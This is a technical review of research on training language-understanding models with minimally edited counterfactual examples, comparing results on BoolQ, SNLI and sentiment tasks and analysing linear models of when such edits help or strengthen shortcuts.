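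The baseline in these experiments is a set of clusters with one question each. The paper describes it as similar to BoolQ, but doesn't say whether the question kept from each cluster was always the seed. If some were edited questions, the baseline isn't quite an ordinary dataset.

### Larger clusters and cheaper edits

The first experiment varied cluster size from one to four at two extreme cost ratios. At a cost ratio of 1, the number of questions stayed at 3,700 while the number of clusters fell from 3,700 to 951. Cluster size made no difference to accuracy on two of the three test sets. At a cost ratio of 0, where edits are free, the number of clusters stayed at 1,000 while questions rose from 1,000 to 4,000. Accuracy rose steadily as the clusters grew, especially on the expert edits and on BoolQ.

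The experiment at a ratio of 1 is the fairer test of editing, because only the kind of question changes. In that experiment, an edited question was roughly as useful as a new one. The experiment with free edits compares 1,000 questions with 4,000, and one would expect the larger set to give better results. It didn't test adding 3,000 new questions instead, so it can't show whether edits are better or worse than other additional data.

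In the second experiment, the budget stayed at 1,500 and the cost ratio varied. Clusters of four beat single questions when the ratio was 0.6 or lower. The likely reason is quantity, since edited and new questions were about equally useful at equal numbers. At 0.6 the budget buys 43% more questions than it would without editing, but at 0.8 it buys only 18% more, and the effect would be hard to see. The benefit probably just became large enough to detect at 0.6 in this experiment, and that threshold could easily change with another budget or a larger test set.

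The abstract by Khashabi and colleagues reports 9% higher robustness and 4.5% stronger generalisation at cost ratios under 60%. It doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases, and the rest of the paper is inconsistent on this. A figure caption gives a gain of 3–5% at a ratio of 0.6, while the main text gives gains of about 10% on the expert edits and 5% on MultiRC at a ratio of 0.33. If all of these are percentage points, the 9% in the abstract contradicts the caption.

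The numbers are consistent if the caption uses points and the others are relative. If the model trained on single questions scored 55% on the expert edits and 66% on MultiRC, which would be plausible for such a small training set, relative gains of 9% and 4.5% would be 5 points and 3 points, the range in the caption. But the introduction describes RoBERTa's accuracy as dropping "by 15%" on edited questions, which matches a fall in points, from 86.1 on BoolQ to 71.1 on the expert edits. The gain in robustness at a ratio of 0.6 is therefore either about 5 points or about 9, and 5 seems more likely.

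### Training on all the data

An appendix to the same paper compares models trained on all the available data. BoolQ has 9,400 training questions, according to Clark and colleagues, and the edited set has 9,727, including the seeds. The training sets in the first two rows below are therefore almost equal in size, though the edited questions come from only 2,408 clusters. All figures are accuracy in percent.

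| RoBERTa trained on | MultiRC | Expert edits | Crowdworkers' edited set | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 70.3 | 71.1 | 68.7 | 86.1 |
| Edited set | 76.5 | 69.3 | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| Both | 78.8 | 76.4 | 81.1 | 85.5 |
| Nothing (most common answer) | 63.4 | 50.7 | 53.2 | 62.2 |
| People | about 83 | – | 89.4 | 89.0 |

Replacing the original training questions with edited ones raised accuracy on the crowdworkers' test questions by almost 10 points, but slightly lowered it on the experts' edits, which were meant to be the independent test of robustness. The crowdworkers had aimed their edits at a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ, so that model's low score of 68.7 is partly a result of how the test was built. The experts hadn't aimed their edits at any model. On this evidence, training on crowdworkers' edits helps a model answer questions edited by crowdworkers, but it's unclear how much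 else the model learns.

Training on both sets gives the best score in three of the four columns and lowers the BoolQ score by only 0.6 points. This is the most attractive option for anyone building a model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of editing, because the combined set is almost twice as large as either part. A fair control would be a model trained on BoolQ plus several thousand new search questions, which the paper doesn't include. The 5.3-point gain on the expert edits could come from the edits, the additional data, or both.

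Two of the test sets are also very small. If a model's true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* questions, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 2.8 points for the 260 MultiRC questions and 2.5 points for the 339 questions in the expert edits. The 95% range is about twice that in each direction, or ±5.6 and ±4.9 points. The uncertainty for the expert edits is larger than this, because the 339 questions belong to only 70 clusters and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong.

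The drop from 71.1 to 69.3 on the expert edits is a difference of six questions, which could easily be chance. The gain from 70.3 to 76.5 on MultiRC is a difference of 16 questions out of 260. Because both models answered the same test, the significance of that gain depends on how many questions exactly one of them got right. The gain passes the usual 5% threshold if that number is below about 67. If the two models' errors were unrelated, it would be about 102. Two models that both started from RoBERTa probably agree more often than that, so the gain may well be real, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. Averaging over five training sets, as in the budget experiments, doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the same 260 questions are used each time.

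The clearest effect of training on edited questions in place of the originals is the drop on BoolQ's test set from 86.1 to 78.6. This is far larger than the standard error, which is about 0.7 points for the set's 3,200 questions. The drop isn't surprising, because BoolQ's questions come from people who hadn't seen the passages, while most of the edited set comes from workers who had. This difference may also help explain the gain on MultiRC, whose question writers also worked from passages. If so, MultiRC is slightly less out of domain for a model trained on edits than for one trained on BoolQ.

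### The same comparison with sentence pairs

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran a more careful comparison on natural language inference. They used the sentence pairs that Kaushik and colleagues' workers had edited from SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 pairs based on descriptions of scenes. They fine-tuned the smaller version of RoBERTa on three kinds of training set: 1,700 seeds with their edits (8,300 examples in total), 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and the 1,700 seeds alone. They drew the ordinary set five times and trained 20 models with different settings on each training set.

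Their main test was MNLI, which has the same task but takes its sentences from ten sources. The models trained on edited data did better than those trained on the seeds alone, but no better than those trained on the same number of ordinary examples, as one would expect if the edits were simply more data. Edited and ordinary data also gave similar results on most of the harder diagnostic tests.

The exception was the negation test, which adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. This introduces a "not" without changing the correct label. Models trained on the edited data did worse on this test than both models trained on ordinary data and models trained on the seeds alone. Huang and colleagues speculate that the edits may have strengthened an association between negative words and contradiction that was already present in the seeds.

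They also counted the distinct sequences of words in each training set. The edited set had 42,500 different four-word sequences, against 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size and 21,500 in the seeds. This is about 70% of the ordinary set's variety, and the proportions for two-word and three-word sequences were similar. The edited set was less varied because the edits were meant to be minimal, so most of each new sentence is a copy. It still did somewhat surprisingly well on MNLI, which may mean that each distinct phrase in it is more useful. But this is only a guess, because they measured variety without controlling for it.

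Huang and colleagues say their result agrees with the BoolQ study by Khashabi and colleagues. They read that study as showing that edits have little benefit once dataset size and cost are equal, and that training on edited data gave similar or worse results on out-of-domain tests. Khashabi and colleagues interpret the same finding more favourably. They argue that if a question in a cluster is as informative as an independent one, editing is worthwhile whenever it is cheaper or real questions are scarce, for example in a language with few resources.

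Both readings fit the experiment at a cost ratio of 1. Each fits the full-data table less well, because Huang and colleagues' summary leaves out the gain on MultiRC, and the claim that edited data stays competitive on every test set is hard to reconcile with the large loss on BoolQ. The main disagreement is about how much an edit costs compared with a new example. Huang and colleagues assume, from Bowman and colleagues' timings, that the two take about equally long. On that assumption, the cost ratio is close to 1 and there is no obvious reason to pay crowdworkers for edits as training data.

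*PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later repeated much of this comparison with other models, training each on either the same human edits or an equal amount of unedited data. RoBERTa scored 70–71% on MNLI either way. On a negation test, replacing unedited with edited data lowered accuracy from 52.5% to 45.8% for RoBERTa, from 41.0% to 35.4% for BERT, and from 45.2% to 35.1% for a third model. The harm to negation has therefore appeared in several models and two laboratories, but it may be specific to this set of edits, which both studies used.

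Bowman and colleagues, who had tried pre-filling annotators' text boxes, also tested whether training on the resulting data helped with other tasks. They trained RoBERTa on 8,500 inference examples and then fine-tuned it on each of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a benchmark that includes BoolQ. The average score was 72.2 when annotators had written in empty boxes, 69.6 when they had edited a copy of the premise, and 70.3 when they had edited a similar sentence. Without any inference training, it was 67.3.

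More than half of the gap between 72.2 and 69.6 comes from one small task made of Winograd schemas, and with a second model, XLNet, the gaps were under one point. These results are good evidence that editing didn't produce a better model, but weaker evidence that it did harm. Editing had still clearly removed a shortcut, because a model that saw only the hypothesis guessed the label correctly 57.9% of the time in the ordinary data and 40.4% of the time in the edited copies. Bowman and colleagues conclude that free writing encourages a useful kind of creativity, and that the shortcuts it brings are a tolerable side effect.

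### Tasks where edits helped at equal size

The results are better in some kinds of text classification. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to recognise positive sentiment, sexism and hate speech. They kept the training set the same size and replaced half of the original examples with human edits, or a quarter for sexism, where the only edits available were ones that made a sexist text harmless. They then tested the models on unedited text from the same source and from a different one. For example, they trained the sentiment model on film reviews and tested it on both film reviews and tweets. The scores below are F1 averaged over the two classes.

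| Task | Same source: unedited training | Same source: with edits | Other source: unedited training | Other source: with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

In every case, the edits lowered the score on the familiar source and raised it on the unfamiliar one, and the gain was substantial for sexism detection. Edits that directly changed what the model had to recognise, such as replacing "females" with "AI" in a sexist sentence, were more effective than general edits such as adding a negation. This difference was also clearest for sexism.

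The contrast with language inference may arise because sexism and sentiment often depend on a few identifiable words, which a small edit is likely to change. Inference depends on how two sentences relate, and answering a yes/no question about a passage is more like inference. But even for sentiment, the advantage is modest. Across four other collections of reviews and tweets, Qiu and colleagues found that human edits raised RoBERTa's average accuracy from 87.1% to 87.7% with training sets of equal size. A method that selected difficult examples from the original reviews, without any edits, reached 89.5%.

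### Training on a whole cluster at once

All of these experiments trained models on each edited example as if it were independent. A model might see a seed early in training and its edit much later, with no sign that the two were related. Dua, Dasigi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension*, changed the training objective so that the model has to compare related questions. They call a group of closely related questions with different answers an *instance bundle*, which is essentially a cluster.

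One of their bundles is about two genera of plants. The seed asks whether Marsilea or Brabejum has *more* species, and the answer is Marsilea. The edited question asks which has *less*, and the answer is Brabejum. Write *ψ*(*q*, *a*) for the probability that the model gives to answer *a* when it reads question *q* with the passage. If *q*₁ is the seed, *a*₁ its gold answer and *q*₂ the edited question, the version that worked best maximises

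log ψ(q₁, a₁) + log [ ψ(q₁, a₁) / (ψ(q₁, a₁) + ψ(q₂, a₁)) ]

The first term is ordinary training, which raises the probability of the right answer. The second compares how well the same answer fits the two questions. Suppose the model ignores the word "more" or "less" and gives "Marsilea" a probability of 0.6 for both questions. The fraction in the second term is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 if the model becomes more confident and gives "Marsilea" 0.9 for both. To raise the fraction, the model has to give "Marsilea" a lower probability for the question with "less" than for the seed. With 0.9 for the seed and 0.1 for the edit, the fraction is 0.9. So a model can't do well on this term unless it uses the word that changed. The second term doesn't work by itself, because it carries no information about the many wrong answers outside the bundle.

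Dua and colleagues first tried this on the HotpotQA questions that compare two things. They edited the questions with simple rules, such as replacing "taller" with "smaller" or swapping the two things. They fine-tuned a T5 model on the original questions, then trained it further in several ways.

| Further training | Exact match on original test questions | Development bundles with every answer right |
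|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 51.2 |
| Edited questions as ordinary examples | 73.9 | 76.7 |
| Edited questions with the comparison term | 77.1 | 87.3 |

About half of the improvement on the original questions comes from training on the edited questions, and the other half comes from comparing them. More than two-thirds of the gain in consistency, the share of bundles with every answer right, comes from the edited questions alone. The consistency scores are somewhat too high for both methods because the training and test edits follow the same rules.

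The result on ROPES, a dataset about causes and effects, more clearly separates the effect of the training method from the effect of extra data. ROPES already contains many pairs of nearly identical questions, so the researchers only had to find them, and no model got any additional questions. Exact match still rose from 65.7 to 76.6 on the development set, and consistency rose from 52.1 to 64.7. On the official test set, which is quite different from the training data, exact match rose by less, from 56.7 to 60.5. When the researchers held out part of the training set for tuning and used the development set as the final test, exact match rose from 66.1 to 75.5.

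The method needs real clusters of questions. Quoref has few natural pairs, so Dua and colleagues used a model's own alternative answers in place of edited questions. The score rose only from 84.8 to 85.0, because most of the alternatives were badly worded versions of the correct answer. This result is one of the better arguments for collecting edited questions, since a dataset without clusters can't benefit much from this kind of training, even if its individual questions are just as good.

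Paired questions can also help at test time. For a comparison question, a program can write the opposite question and assign the two answers to the two questions in the way that has the highest combined probability. This raised the ordinary model's F1 from 79 to 85.5. The model trained with the comparison term scored 85.8 without this method and 90.1 with it. The method only works when the question names the possible answers and a rule can reverse it.

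*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) re-examines these results and points out that consistency tends to rise with accuracy. If a model gets 65.7% of questions right and its correct answers fall at random across pairs, it will get both questions in a pair right about 43% of the time (0.657²). At 76.6% accuracy, the figure is 59%. Dua and colleagues' models scored 52.1% and 64.7% on consistency, so both were more consistent than chance, and the improvement between them is no larger than the higher accuracy alone would produce. The new objective made the model better at ROPES, but there is little sign that it made the model more consistent for a given accuracy.

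The gains were also much smaller when Johnson and Marasović tried the method on CondaQA, whose clusters people had edited by hand. On pairs in which the edit removed a negation from the passage, a 3-billion-parameter question-answering model got both members right 60.7% of the time with ordinary training. Adding the comparison term raised this to 63.8% with one choice of weights and left it unchanged with another. A smaller model went from 42.4% to between 43.4% and 44.9%. CondaQA's edits are in the passage and are more varied than "more" and "less", which may make them harder to learn from.

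Qiu and colleagues use clusters in another way. Their starting point is that a seed and its edit differ in only a few words, so the easiest way for a model to tell them apart is to put a lot of weight on those words and neglect the rest of the sentence. They put each seed and its edit in the same *batch*, the small group of examples a model processes before each update. They then add a *contrastive loss*, which pulls together the model's internal representations of examples with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. The total loss is a weighted average of this and the ordinary one:

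L = λ × (contrastive loss) + (1 − λ) × (ordinary loss)

The researchers chose the weight λ, which lies between 0 and 1, by trial and error. The model now has to distinguish each example from its own edit and from every other example in the batch with a different label. Those other examples differ from it in many words, which should encourage the model to use more of the text.

With this method, RoBERTa's average accuracy on five out-of-domain inference tests rose from 63.8% to 66.8%, compared with 64.7% for the same amount of unedited data. Its accuracy on negation rose from 45.8% to 55.2%, which more than reversed the drop caused by ordinary training on edits. Most of that gain came from putting seeds and edits in the same batch, which raised negation accuracy to 54.4% even without the new loss. The same step raised BERT's negation accuracy by less than a point, so it isn't reliable.

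The contrastive loss also helps models trained without edited data. When trained with such a loss on unedited sentences and machine-made paraphrases of them, RoBERTa averaged 65.9%, less than a point below the result with human edits, and it did slightly better on negation. Most of the apparent benefit of edited data over ordinary training therefore comes from the loss.

The paper also reports that a T5 model trained on 8,300 seeds and edits beat one trained on 20,000 unedited examples, by 64.5% to 61.2% on average. Almost all of this difference comes from one test, which targets models that rely on how many words the two sentences share. The model trained on seeds and edits scored 67.1% on that test, compared with 52.9% for the other model. On the other four tests, the two were within 1.5 points of each other. The gain is useful to anyone worried about this shortcut, but it isn't evidence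 that training on seeds and edits generally beats training on more than twice as many unedited examples.

### Edited data and language models since 2025

More recent studies mostly use a language model to write the edits, and they tend to build the pairing of originals and edits into the training. *SALAD* (2025) first identifies which parts of speech matter most to a classifier's accuracy. It then gives the words in those categories to a language model and asks for the smallest change that flips the label. The edited sentence serves as a negative example in a contrastive loss, much as in Qiu and colleagues' method. For language inference, *SALAD* only turns entailments into contradictions and vice versa, leaving out the neutral label. Qiu and colleagues also found that their contrastive loss worked better without neutral examples, by almost 2 points on average, probably because sentences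 can be neutral in so many unrelated ways.

*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that training a topic classifier on edits written by language models generally improved its accuracy on edits written by people, in all the languages tested. The experiments used SIB200, a multilingual dataset of sentences labelled by topic. This is a harder test than the one on which training with Geva and colleagues' program-written questions had largely failed to help, but topic classification is also easier than reading comprehension.

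The most recent application is to language models that grade the answers of other models. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) starts from an answer and a label for whether it meets some criterion. A language model writes a second answer to the same prompt, one that should get the opposite label. Another model then compares the two answers once in each order, and the pair enters the training data only if the verdict is the same both times. If it isn't, the first model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The training data includes each accepted pair in both orders so that the small judge doesn't learn to favor whichever answer comes first. The two-way comparison is an easy way to filter out bad edits, though both models could still misinterpret the criterion in the same way.

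None of these three studies trained a model on human-edited questions, and nobody appears to have repeated the BoolQ budget experiment with a current language model. BoolQ would no longer be a good dataset for it, because RoBERTa had already reached 86.1% in 2020 and roughly a tenth of the gold answers are wrong or debatable, which leaves very little room to measure an improvement.

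## Theory of when small edits help or hurt

In principle, a small edit can teach a model which part of a question determines the answer in a way that a new question can't. Suppose an annotator changes one word of a twelve-word question and the answer flips from no to yes. The other eleven words, the topic and the passage now appear once with each answer, so none of them predicts the answer within this pair. If every training question had such a partner, a model could learn only from the changed words, so every shortcut should stop working as long as annotators change only what determines the answer.

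Yet in most of the experiments, edited examples were no better for training than the same number of ordinary ones. This is probably because an answer usually depends on several things and a small edit changes only one. The rest stay the same while the answer flips, which makes them look as useless as the shortcuts. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, illustrate this with a premise about a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it, and an annotator makes it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model that learned only from this pair would check the verb but have no reason to check the number of children, so it might accept a hypothesis about three.

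### A linear model of editing

Joshi and He turn this into a mathematical model that is simple enough to solve by hand. The label *y* is +1 for yes and −1 for no, and each example is a list of numbers called features. *Robust features* have the same relation to the label in every dataset. *Spurious features* have a relation to the label that can change from one dataset to the next, which makes them shortcuts. In the training data, both kinds follow the label:

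x_r = y μ_r + noise  
x_s = y μ_s + noise

Here μ_r and μ_s are fixed lists of numbers, and the noise has mean 0 and variance 1. A feature with μ = 0.5 averages 0.5 among the "yes" examples and −0.5 among the "no" examples. The squared norm ‖μ‖², the sum of the squares of the numbers in the list, measures how much a group of features reveals about the label. Joshi and He set it to 1 for both groups, so the shortcuts are as informative as the real evidence.

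The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Least squares chooses the weights that make the average squared difference between this sum and *y* as small as possible. With unlimited unedited data, the weights are

w = μ / (1 + ‖μ‖²) = (μ_r/3, μ_s/3)

because the two groups together have a squared norm of 2. Nothing in the data distinguishes the two kinds of feature, so the model relies on both equally. A model that ignored the spurious features would have the weights (μ_r/2, 0), which is the ideal here.

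A complete edit changes the label from y to −y and moves the robust features from around yμ_r to around −yμ_r, a shift of −2yμ_r, but leaves the spurious features unchanged. When a model trains on originals and edits together, half of its "yes" examples are originals, whose spurious features average μ_s, and half are edited "no" examples, whose spurious features average −μ_s, so the overall average is zero. The same is true of the "no" examples. Least squares then gives the spurious features no weight and recovers the ideal weights exactly. Much of the method's appeal is that annotators don't need to know what the shortcuts are.

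Suppose the robust features come in two groups, such as verbs and numbers, and every edit changes only the first. Let *p* be the squared norm of the edited group, so the unedited group has 1 − *p*. The unedited group keeps its old values while the label flips, so it cancels out just as the spurious features do. The fitted weights are μ_r1/(1 + *p*) for the edited group and zero for everything else, so the model ignores the real evidence in the unedited group as well as the shortcuts.

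### How much the edits have to cover

Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on *p*. Joshi and He define a model's error as the average squared difference between its output and the ideal model's output, on test data in which the spurious features are pure noise. Without edits, the error is 1/6. By their Proposition 1, incomplete edits raise the error whenever *p* is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.77. Edits would therefore have to cover more than three-quarters of the robust evidence to help.

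This threshold is wrong, because the proof in the paper's appendix leaves out a term. To calculate the error for incomplete edits, one needs the average product of the edited and unedited robust features in the test data. The proof sets it to zero. But both groups follow the label, so they tend to rise and fall together, and the average product is μ_r2μ_r1ᵀ. The paper assumes only that the two groups are independent once the label is known, which doesn't remove this relation, and another term in the same calculation includes it. The published and corrected errors are

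published: 1/2 + p/(1 + p) − p  
corrected: (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

The corrected error equals 1/6 at *p* = 1/2, so in this model edits help once they cover more than half of the robust evidence. The table also shows the share of test examples for which the model's output has the right sign. This measure is more familiar and has the same break-even point.

| Training data | Published error | Corrected error | Accuracy |
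|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.167 | 0.167 | 76% |
| Edits with p = 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 69% |
| Edits with p = 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 76% |
| Edits with p = 0.9 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 83% |
| Complete edits (p = 1) | 0 | 0 | 84% |

Edits hurt at 0.25 and help at 0.9 under both formulas. The formulas differ between 0.5 and 0.767, where the proposition wrongly predicts harm. Joshi and He's qualitative point still holds after the correction, but incomplete edits are less risky than they calculated.

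Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, analyse almost the same set-up with Fisher's linear discriminant, a method for separating two groups, and compare the direction of the fitted weights with the ideal direction. With the same squared norms, their formula also breaks even at *p* = 1/2. If the spurious features instead have a squared norm of *S* and the robust ones still have 1, edits help when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *S*). The edits must therefore cover more than 80% of the robust evidence when the shortcut is weak (*S* = 0.25), but only more than 25% when it is strong (*S* = 3). This suggests that edits suit a dataset with one strong shortcut better than a fairly clean one, and BoolQ appears to be fairly clean.

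The choice of test data matters just as much. If the shortcuts still hold, as in a test set from the same source, the model trained without edits gets 92% right, and even complete edits lower this to 84%. If the shortcuts reverse, the model trained without edits gets only 50% right, and edits that cover just a quarter of the evidence raise this to 69%. This fits the results of Sen and colleagues on sentiment, sexism and hate speech, where edits lowered accuracy on data from the training source and raised it on data from a different source.

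The calculation also assumes that every annotator edits the same features, but two people editing the same film review mostly changed different words. Suppose the two groups of robust features are equally informative and each edit changes one of them at random. A robust feature then agrees with the label in all the originals and half the edits, or three-quarters of the examples. A spurious feature agrees only in the originals, which are half the examples. Solving the same equations gives an accuracy of 83%, compared with 76% when all the edits change the same group. Individual edits can therefore be quite incomplete without doing much harm, as long as different edits change different features.

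### Which edits people made

Joshi and He used linguistic rules to sort two sets of human edits by type: the BoolQ edits of Khashabi and colleagues, and the inference edits that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton collected from SNLI. The counts below include both seeds and edits.

| Edit type | Example | BoolQ | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase replacement | "saw" to "had just met" | 1,866 | 2,760 |
| Word replacement | "swimming" to "running" | 1,737 | 1,568 |
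| Negation | adding or removing "not" | 683 | 200 |
| Insertion | "the man" to "the tall man" | 536 | 1,462 |
| Changed quantity | "many children" to "three children" | 414 | 344 |
| Deletion | "the lazy person" to "the person" | 44 | 562 |

About two-thirds of the BoolQ edits replace a word or phrase, and almost none are deletions. These counts are only a rough guide to how varied the edits are, because the categories describe an edit's form rather than what it tests. Replacing a word can change a date, a person or an action, so "word replacement" may cover many robust features while "negation" covers only one.

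### Whether training on one edit type transfers to another

If the theory is right, a model trained on one type of edit should do well on that type and may do worse on the others than a model trained on ordinary data. For natural language inference, Joshi and He fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 seeds and 700 edits of a single type and compared it with a baseline trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. In the main results, the models trained on edits scored lower than the baseline in 11 of the 15 combinations where the training and test types differed. In the worst case, a model trained on insertions scored 55.0% on negation, against 69.3% for the baseline.

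In an appendix, the experiment is repeated with five different samples of the data, and the results change a good deal. The averages are below, in percent.

| Training data | Word | Insertion | Phrase | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.1 | 71.4 | 73.8 | 69.1 | 66.8 | 63.6 |
| Word replacements | 81.8 | 74.0 | 74.9 | 72.4 | 68.8 | 67.0 |
| Insertions | 71.1 | 79.0 | 71.7 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 68.8 |
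| Phrase replacements | 77.2 | 76.6 | 75.4 | 70.8 | 67.3 | 70.4 |

The edited data now wins in 11 of the 15 mismatched combinations instead of losing in 11. Joshi and He write that most of the trends hold across samples. The advantage on matching types does hold, but the harm to other types is consistent only for insertions. Models trained on insertions do worse than the baseline on four of the five other types, with the largest drop on negation, which has only 80 test examples.

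For the BoolQ experiment, Joshi and He used a different mixture because training on edits alone had given results no better than guessing. They replaced 683 of the 9,427 original questions with edits of one type and kept the rest.

| Training data | Word | Negation | Phrase | Quantity | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ only | 65.8 | 62.6 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 57.1 |
| With word replacements | 77.4 | 64.3 | 80.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 |
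| With negations | 63.2 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 65.4 |
| With phrase replacements | 72.3 | 64.9 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 64.9 |

Training on edits beat the baseline in 10 of the 12 mismatched combinations, often by a wide margin. Training on word replacements even led to better scores on phrase replacements than training on phrase replacements did. Negation was the exception, because training on it raised the score on negation by 10 points but lowered the scores on word and phrase replacements by 2 to 3 points, about as much as the results vary between training runs. Part of the general gain may come from the workers having aimed their edits at a model much like the baseline.

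The share of edits in the training data probably explains some of the difference between the two tasks. Edits made up half of the inference data but only 7% of the BoolQ data. When Joshi and He trained inference models on 7,000 examples of which 10% were edits, no mismatched type lost more than 1.5 points, and accuracy on all types together rose from 71.4% to between 72.9% and 73.4%. This is expected from Fan and colleagues' analysis, in which a model trained on unedited data keeps all the robust features along with the shortcuts, while a model trained on edits loses the shortcuts along with some robust features. A weighted average of the two models is closer to the ideal than either one. A training set that includes edits should therefore also keep plenty of ordinary questions.

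### More edits and more kinds of edit

Joshi and He also tested whether using more types of edits improves accuracy on unedited text from other sources. They kept the inference training set at 1,400 examples, started with insertions only, and added one edit type at a time. Accuracy on MNLI rose as the number of types grew. This agrees with the theory, but insertions were the least useful type in the transfer tests, so adding almost any other type might have raised accuracy.

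Other studies also favour variety. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, found that a diverse set of edits reduced unintended bias in detectors of sexism and hate speech. Training on Howard and colleagues' looser machine rewrites of film reviews gave better results than training on human edits in most out-of-domain tests, although human edits worked better when the test reviews were also edited by humans. In the linear model, a larger rewrite has a higher *p* because it changes more of the robust features at once.

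Collecting more edits of the same kinds seems to help less. In Joshi and He's inference experiments, edited data beat an equal amount of ordinary data on MNLI only below about 2,000 examples. They suggest this is because each new ordinary example can add new robust features, whereas new edits tend to repeat familiar changes. When models were trained on BoolQ and tested on MultiRC, edited and ordinary data worked about equally well at around 1,000 examples, but the score then fell as more edited data was added. Joshi and He suspect that the model overfitted to a few types of edit.

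The falling MultiRC scores are hard to reconcile with the full-data comparison by Khashabi and colleagues, where RoBERTa did better on MultiRC after training on the edited set than after training on BoolQ. Joshi and He measured F1 instead of accuracy, and the MultiRC test is small, but neither study explains the disagreement. Results from sentiment analysis are also mixed. In *CREST* (2023), machine-generated edits amounting to 4% of a film-review dataset improved accuracy on every out-of-domain test. Accuracy began to fall when the share reached 85%, then rose again when every review had an edit, which doesn't fit a simple rule that too many edits are harmful.

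A model with better pre-training may also need edits less. On MNLI, BERT scored about the same after training on edited inference data (60.2%) as after training on an equal amount of ordinary data (59.7%). RoBERTa, which had seen much more text in pre-training, scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data. Joshi and He suggest that a stronger model can already learn from the rare but useful examples in ordinary data. However, Fan and colleagues report that edits generally beat an equal amount of original data for both BERT and RoBERTa, including on inference. The result appears to depend on the choice of examples and training settings.

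### When edits strengthen a shortcut

The linear model equates "robust feature" with "changed word", but annotators can only change meaning by changing words. If many of them make a sentence false by adding "not", the word becomes a cue for contradiction in the edited data. Joshi and He found this in the inference edits. Contradictions already made up a high share of the seed hypotheses with a negation word, and that share rose with the edits added.

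Models trained on the edited data relied more on this cue. They scored 49.6% on the negation test that Huang and colleagues had used, while models trained on ordinary data scored 57.5%. On MNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, the scores were 55.7% and 63.3% respectively. The second test is more convincing because its sentences are natural, so the harm to negation isn't just a reaction to the odd phrase that the first test adds.

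The edits also strengthened a cue based on shared words. When more than 90% of a hypothesis's words also appear in the premise, the hypothesis usually follows from the premise, and this was true even more often in the edited data. Small edits leave most of the shared words in place. It's unclear whether the stronger cue did any harm, because models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on examples designed so that the cue fails, which left little room for a difference.

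The negation cue mostly disappeared when Bowman and colleagues' annotators edited a copy of the premise, so editing doesn't always strengthen it. The instructions and the starting text evidently affect which changes people make. For yes/no questions, limiting the number of negations would be a sensible precaution.

### The noise test

*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) offers a more favourable theory, based on what causes the label. In its model, a hidden factor influences both a causal feature x₁ and a non-causal feature x₂, but only x₁ affects the label. In a film review, x₁ might be the reviewer's praise and x₂ the genre. Least squares gives x₂ no weight when x₁ is measured perfectly, because x₂ adds no information, but when x₁ is noisy, it uses x₂ as an indirect clue to x₁'s true value.

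Suppose all the coefficients and variances in the model are 1, and the measurement of x₁ has extra noise with variance *v*. The weights are

weight on x₁ = 3 / (3 + 2v)  
weight on x₂ = v / (3 + 2v)

With no noise, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0. With *v* = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and with very large *v* they approach 0 and 0.5. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents text imperfectly, which has a similar effect even though the text itself isn't noisy in this sense. An editor who changes x₁ and leaves x₂ alone breaks the link between x₂ and the label, so x₂ gets no weight even when x₁ is noisy.

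In the theory's second version, the label causes the features, as when a reviewer's opinion determines what they write. The editor's job is then to write the review that the same person would have written with the opposite opinion and everything else unchanged. Both versions have only one causal feature, so they assume that an edit changes everything that matters, an assumption that Joshi and He drop.

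Kaushik and colleagues tested the theory by replacing words in the training data with random ones. If the words that editors changed correspond to causal features, replacing them should make a model rely more on shortcuts and do worse on text from other sources. Replacing the words that editors left alone should lower accuracy on text from the same source as the training data but raise it on text from other sources. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after replacing all the words of one kind in the film reviews. SVM stands for support vector machine, an older type of classifier, which here used only word counts.

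| Model and scrambled words | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, edited words | −11 | −28.7 |
| SVM, unedited words | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT, edited words | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT, unedited words | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The first prediction clearly holds. The second holds for the SVM, though the gain is small, and fails for BERT. In a related test, people had highlighted the important words in longer reviews instead of editing the text. Scrambling the other words raised accuracy on Yelp by 3.9 points for the Longformer model but lowered it by 14.6 points for the SVM. A different model improved in each test, so the improvement looks less like a general effect.

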